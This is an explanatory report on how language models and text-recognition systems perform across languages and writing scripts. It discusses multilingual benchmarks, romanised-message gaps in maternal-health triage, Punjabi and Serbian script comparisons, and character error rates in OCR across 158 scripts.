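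Routing had a different problem on the hardest of the three tests, which covered knowledge and reasoning. The small models' confidence was almost useless for finding the errors that the larger model could correct. Even among the fifth of answers about which the small models were most confident, 63 to 86 percent were wrong. All the models studied had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so these error rates may not apply to the much larger models in commercial chatbots. A provider that uses routing would still need to check the results separately for each language, since neither equal shares nor high confidence guarantees equal accuracy.

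### Understanding without specialist knowledge

An exam question tests both knowledge and comprehension, so a model that fails a chemistry question in Greek may lack the necessary chemistry knowledge or may have misunderstood the Greek. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension alone, with short items that use common words and require no outside knowledge. In one item, the model reads, partly in the passive voice, that John deceived Mary and Mary deceived Lucy, and must answer whether Mary deceived Lucy.

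Native-speaking linguists adapted 40 such items from English into 11 other languages. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered each item with a single word, three times in each of 40 runs. Forty native speakers of each language, 480 people in all, did the same task. The table gives estimated accuracy, in percent, for seven of the 12 languages.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
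|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English was not the best language for any of the models. It ranked sixth of 12 for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher in Catalan than in English, though Catalan has a tiny fraction of English's speakers and text. On this test, a model could match its English score in another language and still score far below people, which is a problem for measures that treat the English score as the standard. The models matched people in only two of the 36 combinations of model and language: GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian.

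The human scores also help rule out bad translation as the cause of the gaps. If the Japanese items were confusing, Japanese speakers would have struggled too, but they got 98 percent right. DeepSeek-V3 got 51 percent, about the same as guessing yes or no at random.

Moskvina and colleagues counted a response as stable if all three attempts at an item were right or all three were wrong. Grok-3's responses were more stable than people's in nine languages, including Japanese, where it was right only 59 percent of the time. A Japanese speaker who repeated a question to check a wrong answer would usually have got the same mistake again.

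Moskvina and colleagues then looked for characteristics of languages that predicted accuracy. For all three models, similarity to Spanish predicted accuracy better than similarity to English did. The number of speakers had a stronger positive effect on accuracy among languages in non-Latin scripts than among those in Latin script. They infer that a language in a non-Latin script needs much more training data to reach the same accuracy.

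The evidence for that inference is weak. The study measured numbers of speakers, not amounts of text. Japanese has over a hundred million speakers and plenty of digital text, yet it came last for every model. Only five of the 12 languages use non-Latin scripts, and each uses a different one, so we cannot separate the effect of the Greek alphabet, for example, from the effects of other features of Greek. Comparing one language written in two scripts would be a much better test.

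Japanese does far better in Anthropic's table, where it is level with German. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Claude models are newer and reasoned at length, whereas Moskvina and colleagues asked older models for one-word answers. They may have found a weakness that has since disappeared, or one that remains when a model answers quickly. Repeating their test on current models, with and without long reasoning, would show which explanation is right.

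### Translated and locally written questions

Fable 5.2's nearly equal scores in Yoruba and English on Global-MMLU are good evidence that it can understand exam questions in Yoruba and apply its knowledge to answer them. They are weaker evidence that the model is as useful to Yoruba speakers as to English speakers, because the questions were translated from English.

Translation can distort a comparison in either direction. A translator's mistake may leave a question with no correct option, which makes the gap look larger than it is. If 1 percent of the Yoruba questions had this flaw, a model with perfect Yoruba would still lose about 1 percent of its score, and Fable's whole shortfall is 1.5 percent. Translated sentences also often keep the word order and phrasing of the original. A model trained mostly on English may score higher on them than on sentences a Yoruba speaker would naturally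 write, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Testing native speakers on the same items, as Moskvina and colleagues did, can detect questions with no correct option but not the effect of English-like phrasing.

The choice of subjects creates a further problem. Hossen and colleagues report that Shivalika Singh and colleagues, whose 2025 paper introduced Global-MMLU, found that translated tests can preserve cultural assumptions centred on English, and that this can change which multilingual model ranks highest. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) write that translated training prompts also keep an English-centred framing and neglect cultural differences. For some of their data, they therefore had a language model replace foreign references with local ones.

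MMLU includes questions on American law. A model that answers them equally well in English and Yoruba can use that knowledge in both languages, but people in Ibadan are more likely to ask about a Nigerian tenancy agreement than about American law. If the model has little information about Nigerian tenancies, it will answer badly in both languages. Comparing the two will then show no gap, even though the model serves a tenant in Ibadan worse than one in Ohio.

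One response is to replace translated tests with questions that local people write, perhaps from national school exams. But the content of these tests then varies along with the language. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a Nigerian exam in Yoruba and 85 percent on an American exam in English. The 15-point difference could come from the language, the syllabus or the difficulty of the exams, and the scores alone would not show which. Measuring how much accuracy a bilingual Nigerian loses by asking in Yoruba instead of English requires the same questions in both languages.

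This is a good reason to keep parallel tests, but not to start every one of them in English. Test writers could draft half the questions in Yoruba, about matters that concern Yoruba speakers, and translate those into English, so the content would still be the same in both languages. They could then report a separate score for each half. On the half drafted in Yoruba, a low score in both languages would show a lack of local knowledge, and a low score only in Yoruba would show a problem with the language.

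### Easy tests and multiple choice

When a test is too easy for AI systems, their scores bunch together near the top. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all scored between 95 and 96 out of 100 on HealthBench Consensus, one version of a test of health conversations. On HealthBench Professional, which covers uses by clinicians, the same models scored 51.8, 60.5 and 64.7. The first test alone would make the models look equally good. A model's scores in two languages can also match because the test is too easy, so a developer that claims parity should also report results on questions its model often gets wrong.

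Multiple-choice scores depend on the scoring program as well as on the model. In the AfroBench-Lite results of Azime and colleagues, Llama 4 scored 97.6 percent on mathematics in English but only 11.2 percent on knowledge questions in English, less than half the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A model that capable is unlikely to do worse than chance on general knowledge, so the program probably failed to recognise many of its answers because they were not in the expected form. If a model departs from that form more often in Hausa than in English, these scoring errors will make its Hausa look worse than it is.

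Multiple-choice questions also require very little writing, so a model can choose the right answer in Yoruba without being able to write a decent Yoruba paragraph. GPT-4.1 scored 84.4 on recognising what users wanted in African languages but 47.3 on translating into them from English or French. These scores use different scales and are not directly comparable, but every proprietary and open model in the table above had more trouble with translation than with sorting texts by topic. Azime and colleagues attribute this to the need to write the language as well as understand it.

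Tests of longer, open-ended answers are closer to how people use chatbots. Salamanca and colleagues used such tests to evaluate Tiny Aya, a family of open models with 3.35 billion parameters that they trained on 70 languages. Tiny Aya scored 5 points higher on average than the next-best open model of similar size on one of these tests, mDolly. They also checked whether the model replied in the language of the request and whether its replies sounded natural, because users would notice failures of either kind at once but a multiple-choice test would not detect them.

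Outperforming other small models does not show how close a model comes to writing as well in Yoruba as in English. Comparing quality across languages requires a judge who is equally strict in each, and language models are least reliable as judges in languages with little text. Human judges who know both languages well would be better, but they are expensive, which helps to explain why the results developers report for each language mostly come from multiple-choice questions.

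### Languages without a test

Anthropic's table covers only 15 languages and gives one score for each, so it has no separate result for romanised Hindi, for example. On the same page, Anthropic advises customers to submit text in its native script. AfroBench covers many more African languages, but its 64 are a small part of the more than 2,000 spoken in Africa.

Azime and colleagues sorted African languages by how ready they are to be included in AI safety tests. FLORES-200, a widely used translation test, includes 57 African languages. The researchers placed all the others in the lowest category, "foundational support needed", except Nigerian Pidgin, which they describe as the most widely spoken language in Africa.

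Yoruba has the lowest score in Anthropic's table, but many African languages are served worse. When Yu and colleagues combined three large collections of text, they found 258 million tokens of Yoruba and 93 million of Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya with tens of millions of speakers. Both were among the 20 African languages with the most text.

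## The same language in two scripts

Researchers can test the effect of script better within one language that has several scripts than by comparing different languages, because they can ask a model the same questions in the same words and change only the characters. If the model's accuracy differs between scripts by more than chance would explain, there is a script gap.

Some pairs of scripts isolate the effect of script better than others. Serbian Cyrillic and Latin letters correspond almost one to one, so a program can convert a Serbian text without losing anything. Converting Punjabi between its two main scripts is harder, because Shahmukhi usually leaves out short vowels that Gurmukhi shows. A test that uses romanised text also measures the effect of irregular spelling.

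### Exam questions in two alphabets

Several Turkic languages use more than one script. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same school exam questions in two scripts for four of these languages. The table shows how the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored in each script and how many words in that script are in FineWeb 2, a large public collection of web text.

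| Language | Better script (% correct) | Other script (% correct) | Web text (millions of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean Tatar | Latin, 80.0 | Cyrillic, 66.1 | Latin 21.4, Cyrillic 1.9 |
| Kazakh | Cyrillic, 82.7 | Latin, 78.0 | Cyrillic 1,837, Latin 0 |
| Uyghur | Arabic, 70.8 | Latin, 64.5 | no Uyghur in the collection |
| Uzbek | Latin, 68.6 | Cyrillic, 67.9 | Latin 617, Cyrillic 492 |

Latin letters had no general advantage. Claude did better in whichever script has more text on the web, and about equally well in both scripts for Uzbek, where the amounts are similar. Some of the other models did not always follow this pattern. Isbarov and colleagues note that almost all Uyghur text is in Arabic script, but Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 28 percent on the Uyghur questions in that script and 41 percent in Latin.

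The Kazakh result also shows how much can carry over from one script to another. FineWeb 2 contains no Kazakh in Latin letters, yet Claude lost fewer than 5 points when the questions were in that script. Claude's training text may have included some Latin-script Kazakh from elsewhere, but surely far less than Cyrillic Kazakh.

### Messages to a maternal health service

Exam questions have tidy spelling and full sentences. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models on 3,153 real WhatsApp messages to an Indian non-profit that advises on pregnancy and newborn care. English accounted for 321 messages, and the rest were in Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi or Nepali. People had romanised 63 percent of the messages in these six languages. The share was 82 percent in Hindi, 73 in Telugu, 64 in Punjabi, 45 in Kannada, 41 in Nepali and 39 in Marathi.

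The task was triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs help. Eight models classified each message as emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information. Khullar and colleagues compared the results with labels from human annotators, who agreed with one another on 87.5 percent of a sample of 200 messages. The main score, weighted F1, combines two measures for each class: the share of messages the model assigned to the class that belong in it, and the share of messages belonging in the class that the model assigned to it. It then averages the results across classes in proportion to their size, and a perfect score is 100.

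Every model did worst on romanised messages. The loss was between 1 and 8 points on average for the five strongest models, and almost 7 points for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. The largest loss for any model and language was 24 points, in Nepali. Scores for two of the stronger models show how much the loss varied:

| Language | GPT-4o, native script | GPT-4o, romanised | Loss | Qwen3-80B, native script | Qwen3-80B, romanised | Loss |
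|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 82.0 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 2.8 | 81.8 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 3.7 | 67.4 | 55.9 | 11.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 8.4 | 77.6 | 66.6 | 11.0 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 8.2 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 8.9 | 80.1 | 68.3 | 11.8 |
| All six, pooled | 78.5 | 75.9 | 2.6 | 78.2 | 70.5 | 7.7 |

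The pooled figures understate the script gap because the two pools contain different mixtures of languages. GPT-4o's pooled loss is smaller than its loss in any single language. Hindi, in which GPT-4o did fairly well, makes up 40 percent of the romanised messages but only 15 percent of those in native script, while Marathi, its worst language, is much more common in native script. If each language counts equally, the average loss is 5.8 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for Qwen3-80B.

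The real romanised and native-script messages also came from different people, who may have had different problems. To compare the same content in both scripts, Khullar and colleagues took 453 HealthBench prompts, which physicians had already sorted by urgency, and used GPT-4o to translate each one into all six languages, in native script and in Latin letters. Five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3 points, much as it had on the real messages.

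This is good evidence that the gap does not come only from differences between patients. The size of the gap is less certain, because GPT-4o wrote the romanised text. It probably spells more regularly than someone typing on a phone, which would make the test too easy, but it may also write poor romanised Kannada, which would make the test too hard.

### Which mistakes became more common

Models scored lower on romanised messages, but mostly not because they missed more emergencies. The table gives the average results of four leading models on the real messages, as percentages of the emergencies or non-emergencies in each group.

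| Correct class | Model's answer | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | emergency | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency | non-emergency | 16.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Emergency | insufficient information | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergency | non-emergency | 77.3 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-emergency | emergency | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Non-emergency | insufficient information | 20.2 | 12.8 | 25.2 |

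Models answered "insufficient information" to romanised non-emergencies about twice as often as to those in native script. When one woman asked in romanised Hindi what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy, GPT-4o called the message too vague to classify. It correctly classified a very similar question in Marathi script as a non-emergency. False alarms also nearly doubled with romanised text. But models misclassified emergencies as non-emergencies less often when the messages were romanised, 15.3 percent of the time compared with 21.2 percent in native script.

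The consequences depend on how the service handles an answer of "insufficient information". If it passes these messages to a nurse, along with those the model classifies as emergencies, about 85 percent of romanised emergencies reach a nurse, compared with 79 percent of those in native script. People who write in Latin letters would be slightly safer, but nurses would have many more routine questions to read. If the service instead asks the sender to explain again, more of the romanised emergencies will be delayed, and some people may give up.

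The models missed about a third of emergencies in every script, including English. For a clinic deciding whether to use one of these models, that is a more serious problem than the script gap.

### Converting romanised messages

A service can convert a romanised message into its native script before classifying it. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the messages, then gave them to two models to classify. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0. Both ended within 2 points of their scores on messages that people had written in native script. Translating the romanised messages into English instead raised the scores slightly less, to 78.9 and 77.1.

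Converting the script did not change the patients or their problems, so neither can explain the improvement. But the conversion may also have tidied up spelling and abbreviations, so the change of script alone may not account for all of the improvement.

GPT-4o understood the romanised messages well enough to convert them, and then classified its own conversions more accurately than the originals. This suggests that the gap arises partly because the model fails to use what it has understood. Khullar and colleagues tested that idea with another model, Qwen3-32B, on the HealthBench prompts. They kept only the pairs for which GPT-5.1 judged that the model's written reasoning showed adequate understanding of both versions. The romanised versions still scored 3.8 points lower. In one case, the user had stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The reasoning on the romanised Hindi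 version correctly noted all of this, but the model still rated the case one level below emergency, the level the physicians had assigned.

Conversion can also make triage less safe. Khullar and colleagues told the model in a single prompt to rewrite each message in clean native script, reason step by step and then classify it. GPT-4o's overall score on romanised messages rose by almost 2 points, but the share of emergencies it recognised fell from 64 to 52 percent. The prompt combined conversion with step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment does not show which caused the drop.

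Converting only some of the messages worked better. The model first classified every message as written, and only those it labeled "insufficient information" were converted and classified again. These were 24 percent of messages for GPT-4o and 16 percent for Qwen3-80B.

| Model | Method | Score, romanised | Emergencies recognised, romanised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no conversion | 75.9 | 64.3 |
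| GPT-4o | convert every message | 77.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | convert only unclear messages | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-80B | no conversion | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-80B | convert every message | 77.1 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-80B | convert only unclear messages | 76.4 | 71.5 |

The selective method cannot catch an emergency that the model dismisses on the first attempt, because that message gets no second attempt. Still, it was the only method that found clearly more emergencies with both models, and a service could adopt it without waiting for a better model.

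### The estimate of 2 million errors

Khullar and colleagues write that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million excess errors at this one organisation. They multiply the 41 million people its programmes have reached by 56 percent, the share of messages that were romanised, and by an average penalty of 8.6 percent.

None of the three numbers fits this calculation exactly. The 41 million are all the caregivers and patients reached since 2014, and nobody has estimated how many would ever message an AI triage system. The 56 percent is a share of messages, not people, in a sample the researchers drew to cover all the languages. The 8.6 percent is an average over models, including weak ones that a careful organisation would not choose. With GPT-4o's pooled loss of 2.6 points, the same calculation gives about 600,000. One person may send many messages, though, which would raise the total.

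For the four leading models, almost all of the additional errors were non-emergencies put in the wrong class, so the figure is not an estimate of missed emergencies. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) cites the work as potentially affecting 2 million maternal health cases a year, but the calculation does not include a time period. The calculation is best read as an illustration that a gap of a few points matters when a service has millions of users.

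### Punjabi in three scripts

The clearest direct test of one language in several scripts uses Punjabi. In *Not Truly Multilingual*, Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026) present PuMVR, a set of 1,000 picture questions, each written in Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and Latin letters. They tested ten models on 375 of them. The questions cover Punjabi objects, festivals, landmarks, text within pictures, analogies and simple logic. For each question, a model saw the picture and four possible answers in one script and had to copy the correct answer. Independent checkers who knew the scripts found the versions almost always equivalent.

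Nine of the ten models did worse in Shahmukhi than in either of the other scripts. On average they scored 76 percent in Gurmukhi, 74 in romanised Punjabi and 69 in Shahmukhi. The largest gap was 16 points, for Llama 3.2 11B. The difference between Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi was statistically significant for eight models. Users of Shahmukhi, the customary script for Punjabi in Pakistan, are therefore at the greatest disadvantage here. A study that compared only Gurmukhi with romanised text would have missed this.

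PuMVR tests knowledge and reading more than vision. About 95 percent of the pictures are AI-generated, and GPT-4o answered 74 percent of the Gurmukhi questions correctly without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that pictures raise accuracy without closing the script gap. GPT-4o's gap between Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi did stay at about 4 points with pictures, but its gap between Gurmukhi and romanised text shrank from 11.7 points to 4.0.

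Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina also varied the script inside the picture, as when someone photographs a Gurmukhi sign and asks about it in Shahmukhi. Switching the script of the question changed accuracy by at most 20 points for the four proprietary models, but by 55 points for Llama 3.2 11B when the text in the picture was in Gurmukhi.

In a further experiment, they asked models to reason through five steps before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87 to 66 percent in Shahmukhi but barely changed in Gurmukhi. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 94 to 60 percent in Gurmukhi but held steady in Shahmukhi. They take this as a sign that models reason differently in different scripts. However, some replies may have ended before the answer, because the settings they list for all their experiments limit a reply to 128 tokens, which is very little for five steps of reasoning.

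### The Script Consistency Rate

To check whether a model gets the same questions right in each script, Singh and colleagues propose the Script Consistency Rate, or SCR:

SCR = questions answered correctly in every script ÷ all questions

GPT-4o scored between 87 and 91 percent in the three Punjabi scripts, but its SCR was 78 percent. Kimi-VL had the lowest SCR of any model, at 24.8 percent.

These figures look alarming partly because the SCR counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in every script. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time in each of three scripts. If its mistakes in one script are unrelated to its mistakes in the others, it will be right in all three on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73 percent of questions. If it makes its mistakes on the same questions in every script, the SCR will be 90 percent. A low SCR can therefore reflect low accuracy, inconsistency or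 both. To separate them, one can compare the SCR with the value expected from unrelated mistakes and with the highest possible value, which is the model's accuracy in its worst script.

| Model | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Romanised | SCR | SCR if mistakes were unrelated | Highest possible SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9 | 88.5 | 92.3 | 85.6 | 76.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 86.7 | 86.9 | 78.1 | 68.5 | 86.7 |
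| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 83.5 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 62.1 | 45.9 | 60.3 | 27.5 | 17.2 | 45.9 |
| Kimi-VL | 51.2 | 48.5 | 59.7 | 24.8 | 14.8 | 48.5 |

Kimi-VL's SCR could not have exceeded 48.5 percent even with perfect consistency, so its low SCR is largely due to low accuracy. Gemini's SCR was close to its maximum possible value. Across all ten models, the SCR was on average 10.2 points higher than it would be if mistakes in different scripts were unrelated, so success in one script makes success in the others more likely.

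A small accuracy gap between scripts does not guarantee consistent answers. Qwen2-VL-72B had the smallest gap of any model, at 4 points, yet its SCR was almost exactly what we would expect if its mistakes in the two scripts were unrelated. Singh and colleagues suggest that its high accuracy left little room for its SCR to exceed this baseline. But Gemini was more accurate and still beat its own baseline by 9 points, and Qwen had 26 points of room. Qwen may be as inconsistent as it looks. Missing data could also play a part, because Singh and colleagues left empty replies out of the accuracy figures, which they say mainly affected Qwen2-VL-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.

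Models can give different answers to an identical question, so researchers should also ask each question three times in Gurmukhi and measure how often all three answers are right. Singh and colleagues did not report such a test. They ran the models with very little randomness, so repeated answers would probably have matched closely. This baseline may differ between scripts. Khullar and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B changed its triage decisions more often on romanised messages when they varied the amount of randomness.

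It would help, too, to reword each question within one script. If a new wording in Gurmukhi changed as many answers as a switch to Shahmukhi, the model would be sensitive to the form of questions in general and not to script in particular. Without that comparison, it is too strong to say, as *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* does, that 12.8 percent of GPT-4o's knowledge is locked to a script. *Not Truly Multilingual* more cautiously calls the answers inconsistent. It also reports that worked examples in another script helped GPT-4o about as much as examples in the script of the question, which would be surprising if much of its knowledge were locked. (Failure to recall facts across scripts is one possible cause of the gap among several.)

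### Serbian

Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, so it can be used to compare the effects of rewording a sentence and changing its script, at least inside a model. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) wrote 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts, along with paraphrases and unrelated sentences. Karne then used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either.

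Averaged over five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Changing the script therefore altered the model's internal activity slightly less than changing the wording did. The overlap for the same sentence in two scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest to 0.65 in the largest.

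This is encouraging for Serbian speakers who use large models, but Karne measured internal activity, not the accuracy of answers. With an overlap of 0.65, the answers could still differ a lot. Researchers write short labels describing what each such feature responds to, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that these labels fail more often in Cyrillic. At the deepest layer tested in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the failure rates were 37 percent in Cyrillic and 28 percent in Latin. A safety monitor that relied on the labels could therefore work less well for Serbian in Cyrillic.

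*Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024) compared how accurately small models answered questions in Serbian when trained and tested in Latin script and when trained and tested in Cyrillic. All of them did better in Latin. The gap was widest for BERTić, a model built for Serbian and closely related languages. Its list of tokens was probably too short to cover Cyrillic well.

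### Newer models and romanised writing

Developers have since replaced the leading models in the triage and Punjabi studies, and neither study included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The script gap has probably narrowed, as the gap between languages has, but that is a guess until someone repeats the tests.

*The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) tested writing by having four models rewrite 142 English questions and their answers in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost always used Latin letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to Telugu script in 17 percent of its Telugu answers, sometimes for whole paragraphs. Qwen3.5-35B left 16 percent of its Kannada answers wholly or almost wholly in English.

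Native speakers also rated 72 of the answers for qualities such as naturalness and level of formality. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.7 out of 12, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.3 and Qwen3.5-35B averaged 4.5. An automatic measure of similarity to the English original gave the first two almost the same score. It also gave a perfect score to answers that Qwen had left in English, so a developer who relied on it could miss the failures users would notice first.

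The ratings are rough. Each language had one rater, and Sharma and colleagues picked many of the answers because something had gone wrong with them. They did not ask for the same answers in native script, so the study does not measure a gap between scripts. It does show that models released in 2026 could still fail at a basic part of the task.

### Advice to use native script

The triage results support Anthropic's advice to submit text in its native script, but most of the Hindi speakers who wrote to the health service did not write that way. A developer can convert messages automatically, but users would have to change their keyboards and habits, which some cannot do.

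*Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) asked people about Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals. Of 60 responses that treated it as a practical workaround, 24 mentioned convenience (such as faster typing), 10 mentioned people who cannot read Arabic script, and 9 mentioned poor support for Arabic in software. Other respondents thought nobody should use Arabizi, often because Arabic keyboards are now easy to find or they felt a duty to write Arabic in its own script. A fair system could serve people well in either script and leave the choice to them.

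Automatic conversion solves only part of the problem for a chatbot. A triage system returns a label, so the script of its output does not matter. A chatbot that converts a romanised question into Devanagari must still reply in letters that the person can read, and the failures that Sharma and colleagues found occur at this step. Conversion also adds work for each message and changes the number of tokens, and therefore the price.

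The alternative is to train models on romanised text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a way to produce such text in 12 South Asian languages, including Punjabi and Urdu. A language model translates English documents into native script, a program removes the translations that score poorly, and some of the rest are romanised. This could supply text that the web lacks. However, machine-made romanisation is likely to be more regular than the spelling in phone messages, so developers would need to test the trained models on real messages.

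Anyone choosing a model should test it in the script its users write. *Script Sensitivity* (2026) compared models on Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, in its own script and in Latin letters. Only two of the five best models in Sinhala script were also among the five best in Latin letters, and larger models did no better than smaller ones in either script.

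## Recognition of printed text and speech

When someone photographs a medicine label or leaves a voice message, an AI system must turn the image or sound into text before it can answer. Recognising characters is a different ability from understanding a language. A person can copy a Finnish label letter by letter without knowing any Finnish, but a model that answers typed Khmer questions well is no help with a photographed Khmer label if it misreads the letters.

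Many current systems for reading printed text are vision-language models, which take in an image and generate text much as a chatbot does. Their knowledge of a language can help them fill in a smudged letter, but it can also cause errors. Kargaran and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on Chinese and found that it tended to write common words in place of rare characters that look similar.

### Character error rate

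The usual measure of recognition is the character error rate, or CER. If a transcription has S wrong characters, D missing characters and I extra characters, and the correct text has N characters, then:

CER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose a system transcribes ਪਾਣੀ, the Punjabi word for "water", as ਪਾਨੀ. One of the four characters is wrong, so the character error rate (CER) is 25 percent. The CER can exceed 100 percent if the system invents a long passage, because every extra character counts as an error.

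The character error rate (CER) gives every character the same importance. "Give the child 5 ml of the syrup twice a day" has 34 characters, not counting spaces. If a system writes "15 ml" instead of "5 ml", the one added character gives a CER of 2.9 percent. That transcription would pass the main measure of *GlotOCR Bench*, which allows errors of up to 5 percent, although it triples the dose. Writing "sirup" for "syrup" gives the same CER and does no harm.

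Equal character error rates (CERs) in two scripts may not mean equally readable text. One wrong letter in "water" gives a CER of 20 percent and leaves the word recognisable, but the Chinese word is a single character, 水, so one mistake destroys it. *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (Moore and Lauren, 2026) explains that Tibetan writers mark the boundaries between syllables but not between words. A missing boundary mark counts as one character error but spoils the syllables on both sides.

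It is also unclear what error rate is good enough. Moore and Lauren report that earlier work on Tibetan treated 10 percent as acceptable for transcription and 5 percent as a target for text mining, without validating either figure. They tested usefulness more directly by translating the recognised text into English and comparing that translation with one made from the correct text. The systems that met a rough target for translation got at most 4.7 percent of syllables wrong. For finding names of people and places, no error rate separated the systems that did well from those that did badly, so a user who needs one name from a document learns little from an average CER.

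### Results across 158 scripts

In April 2026, Kargaran and colleagues tested 12 open models and two proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1, on *GlotOCR Bench*. The benchmark has 16,375 sentences, 4,000 of them in Latin script. To avoid penalising systems for formatting, the researchers scored four versions of each transcription, including one in reverse order and one in lower case, and kept the best result. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each of four systems transcribed with a CER of 5 percent or less.

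| System | Latin | Nine mid-resource scripts | 148 low-resource scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3 | 82.7 | 7.7 |
| dots.ocr | 91.8 | 78.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2 | 39.7 | 0.3 |

Kargaran and colleagues conclude that most systems perform well in fewer than ten scripts, and even the strongest in no more than thirty. The limit of thirty is generous, since Gemini transcribed at least one sentence acceptably in 28 scripts but more than half of the sentences in only 22.

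Gemini's average of 7.7 percent across the 148 low-resource scripts is representative of hardly any of them. It scored zero in 130 and averaged 63 percent in the other 18. It did better in Tamil, Gujarati and Armenian than in Latin. The open model dots.ocr has the same average but works for users of different scripts. In Thaana, the script of the Maldives, dots.ocr scored 69 percent and Gemini scored zero. In Odia, an Indian script with tens of millions of users, dots.ocr scored zero and Gemini scored 82 percent.

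Many of the 148 scripts are historical, and a failure to transcribe one such as Linear B affects scholars rather than patients. Excluding the historical scripts would not change the results much, though. According to the World's Writing Systems catalogue, Unicode 17 had 70 ancient or historic scripts. Even if all 70 were among the 130 scripts on which Gemini scored zero, at least 60 others would remain at zero, and its average over the rest of the low-resource group would be at most about 15 percent.

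Scores are uncertain for scripts with very few sample sentences, but the main scripts still in use had at least 100 each. With 100 sentences, a score of 19 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points.

| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr | GPT-4.1 | Best of the 14 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 93.5 | 90.2 | 65.8 | 93.5 |
| Gurmukhi | 85 | 89 | 20 | 89 |
| Arabic | 58.8 | 63.2 | 39.5 | 63.2 |
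| Tamil | 99 | 88 | 73 | 99 |
| Sinhala | 74 | 89 | 1 | 89 |
| Tibetan | 19 | 76 | 0 | 81 |
| Ethiopic | 19 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Myanmar | 32 | 13 | 0 | 32 |
| Khmer | 28 | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| N'Ko | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sinhala and Tibetan readers could get good results on clean images if they knew which system to choose. Readers of Khmer and of Myanmar script, which is used for Burmese, had no good option. Every system scored zero on N'Ko, which people use for Manding languages in West Africa, and on Adlam and Ol Chiki, the script of Santali. Mongolian also scored zero, but the researchers' software could only set its vertical script horizontally, so that result is weak evidence of how the systems handle ordinary Mongolian pages.

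Arabic script also had poor results for a script with so much digital text. Kargaran and colleagues attribute this to its similar-looking letters, its optional marks and the variety of languages that use it. They do not give a separate result for Punjabi written in Shahmukhi.

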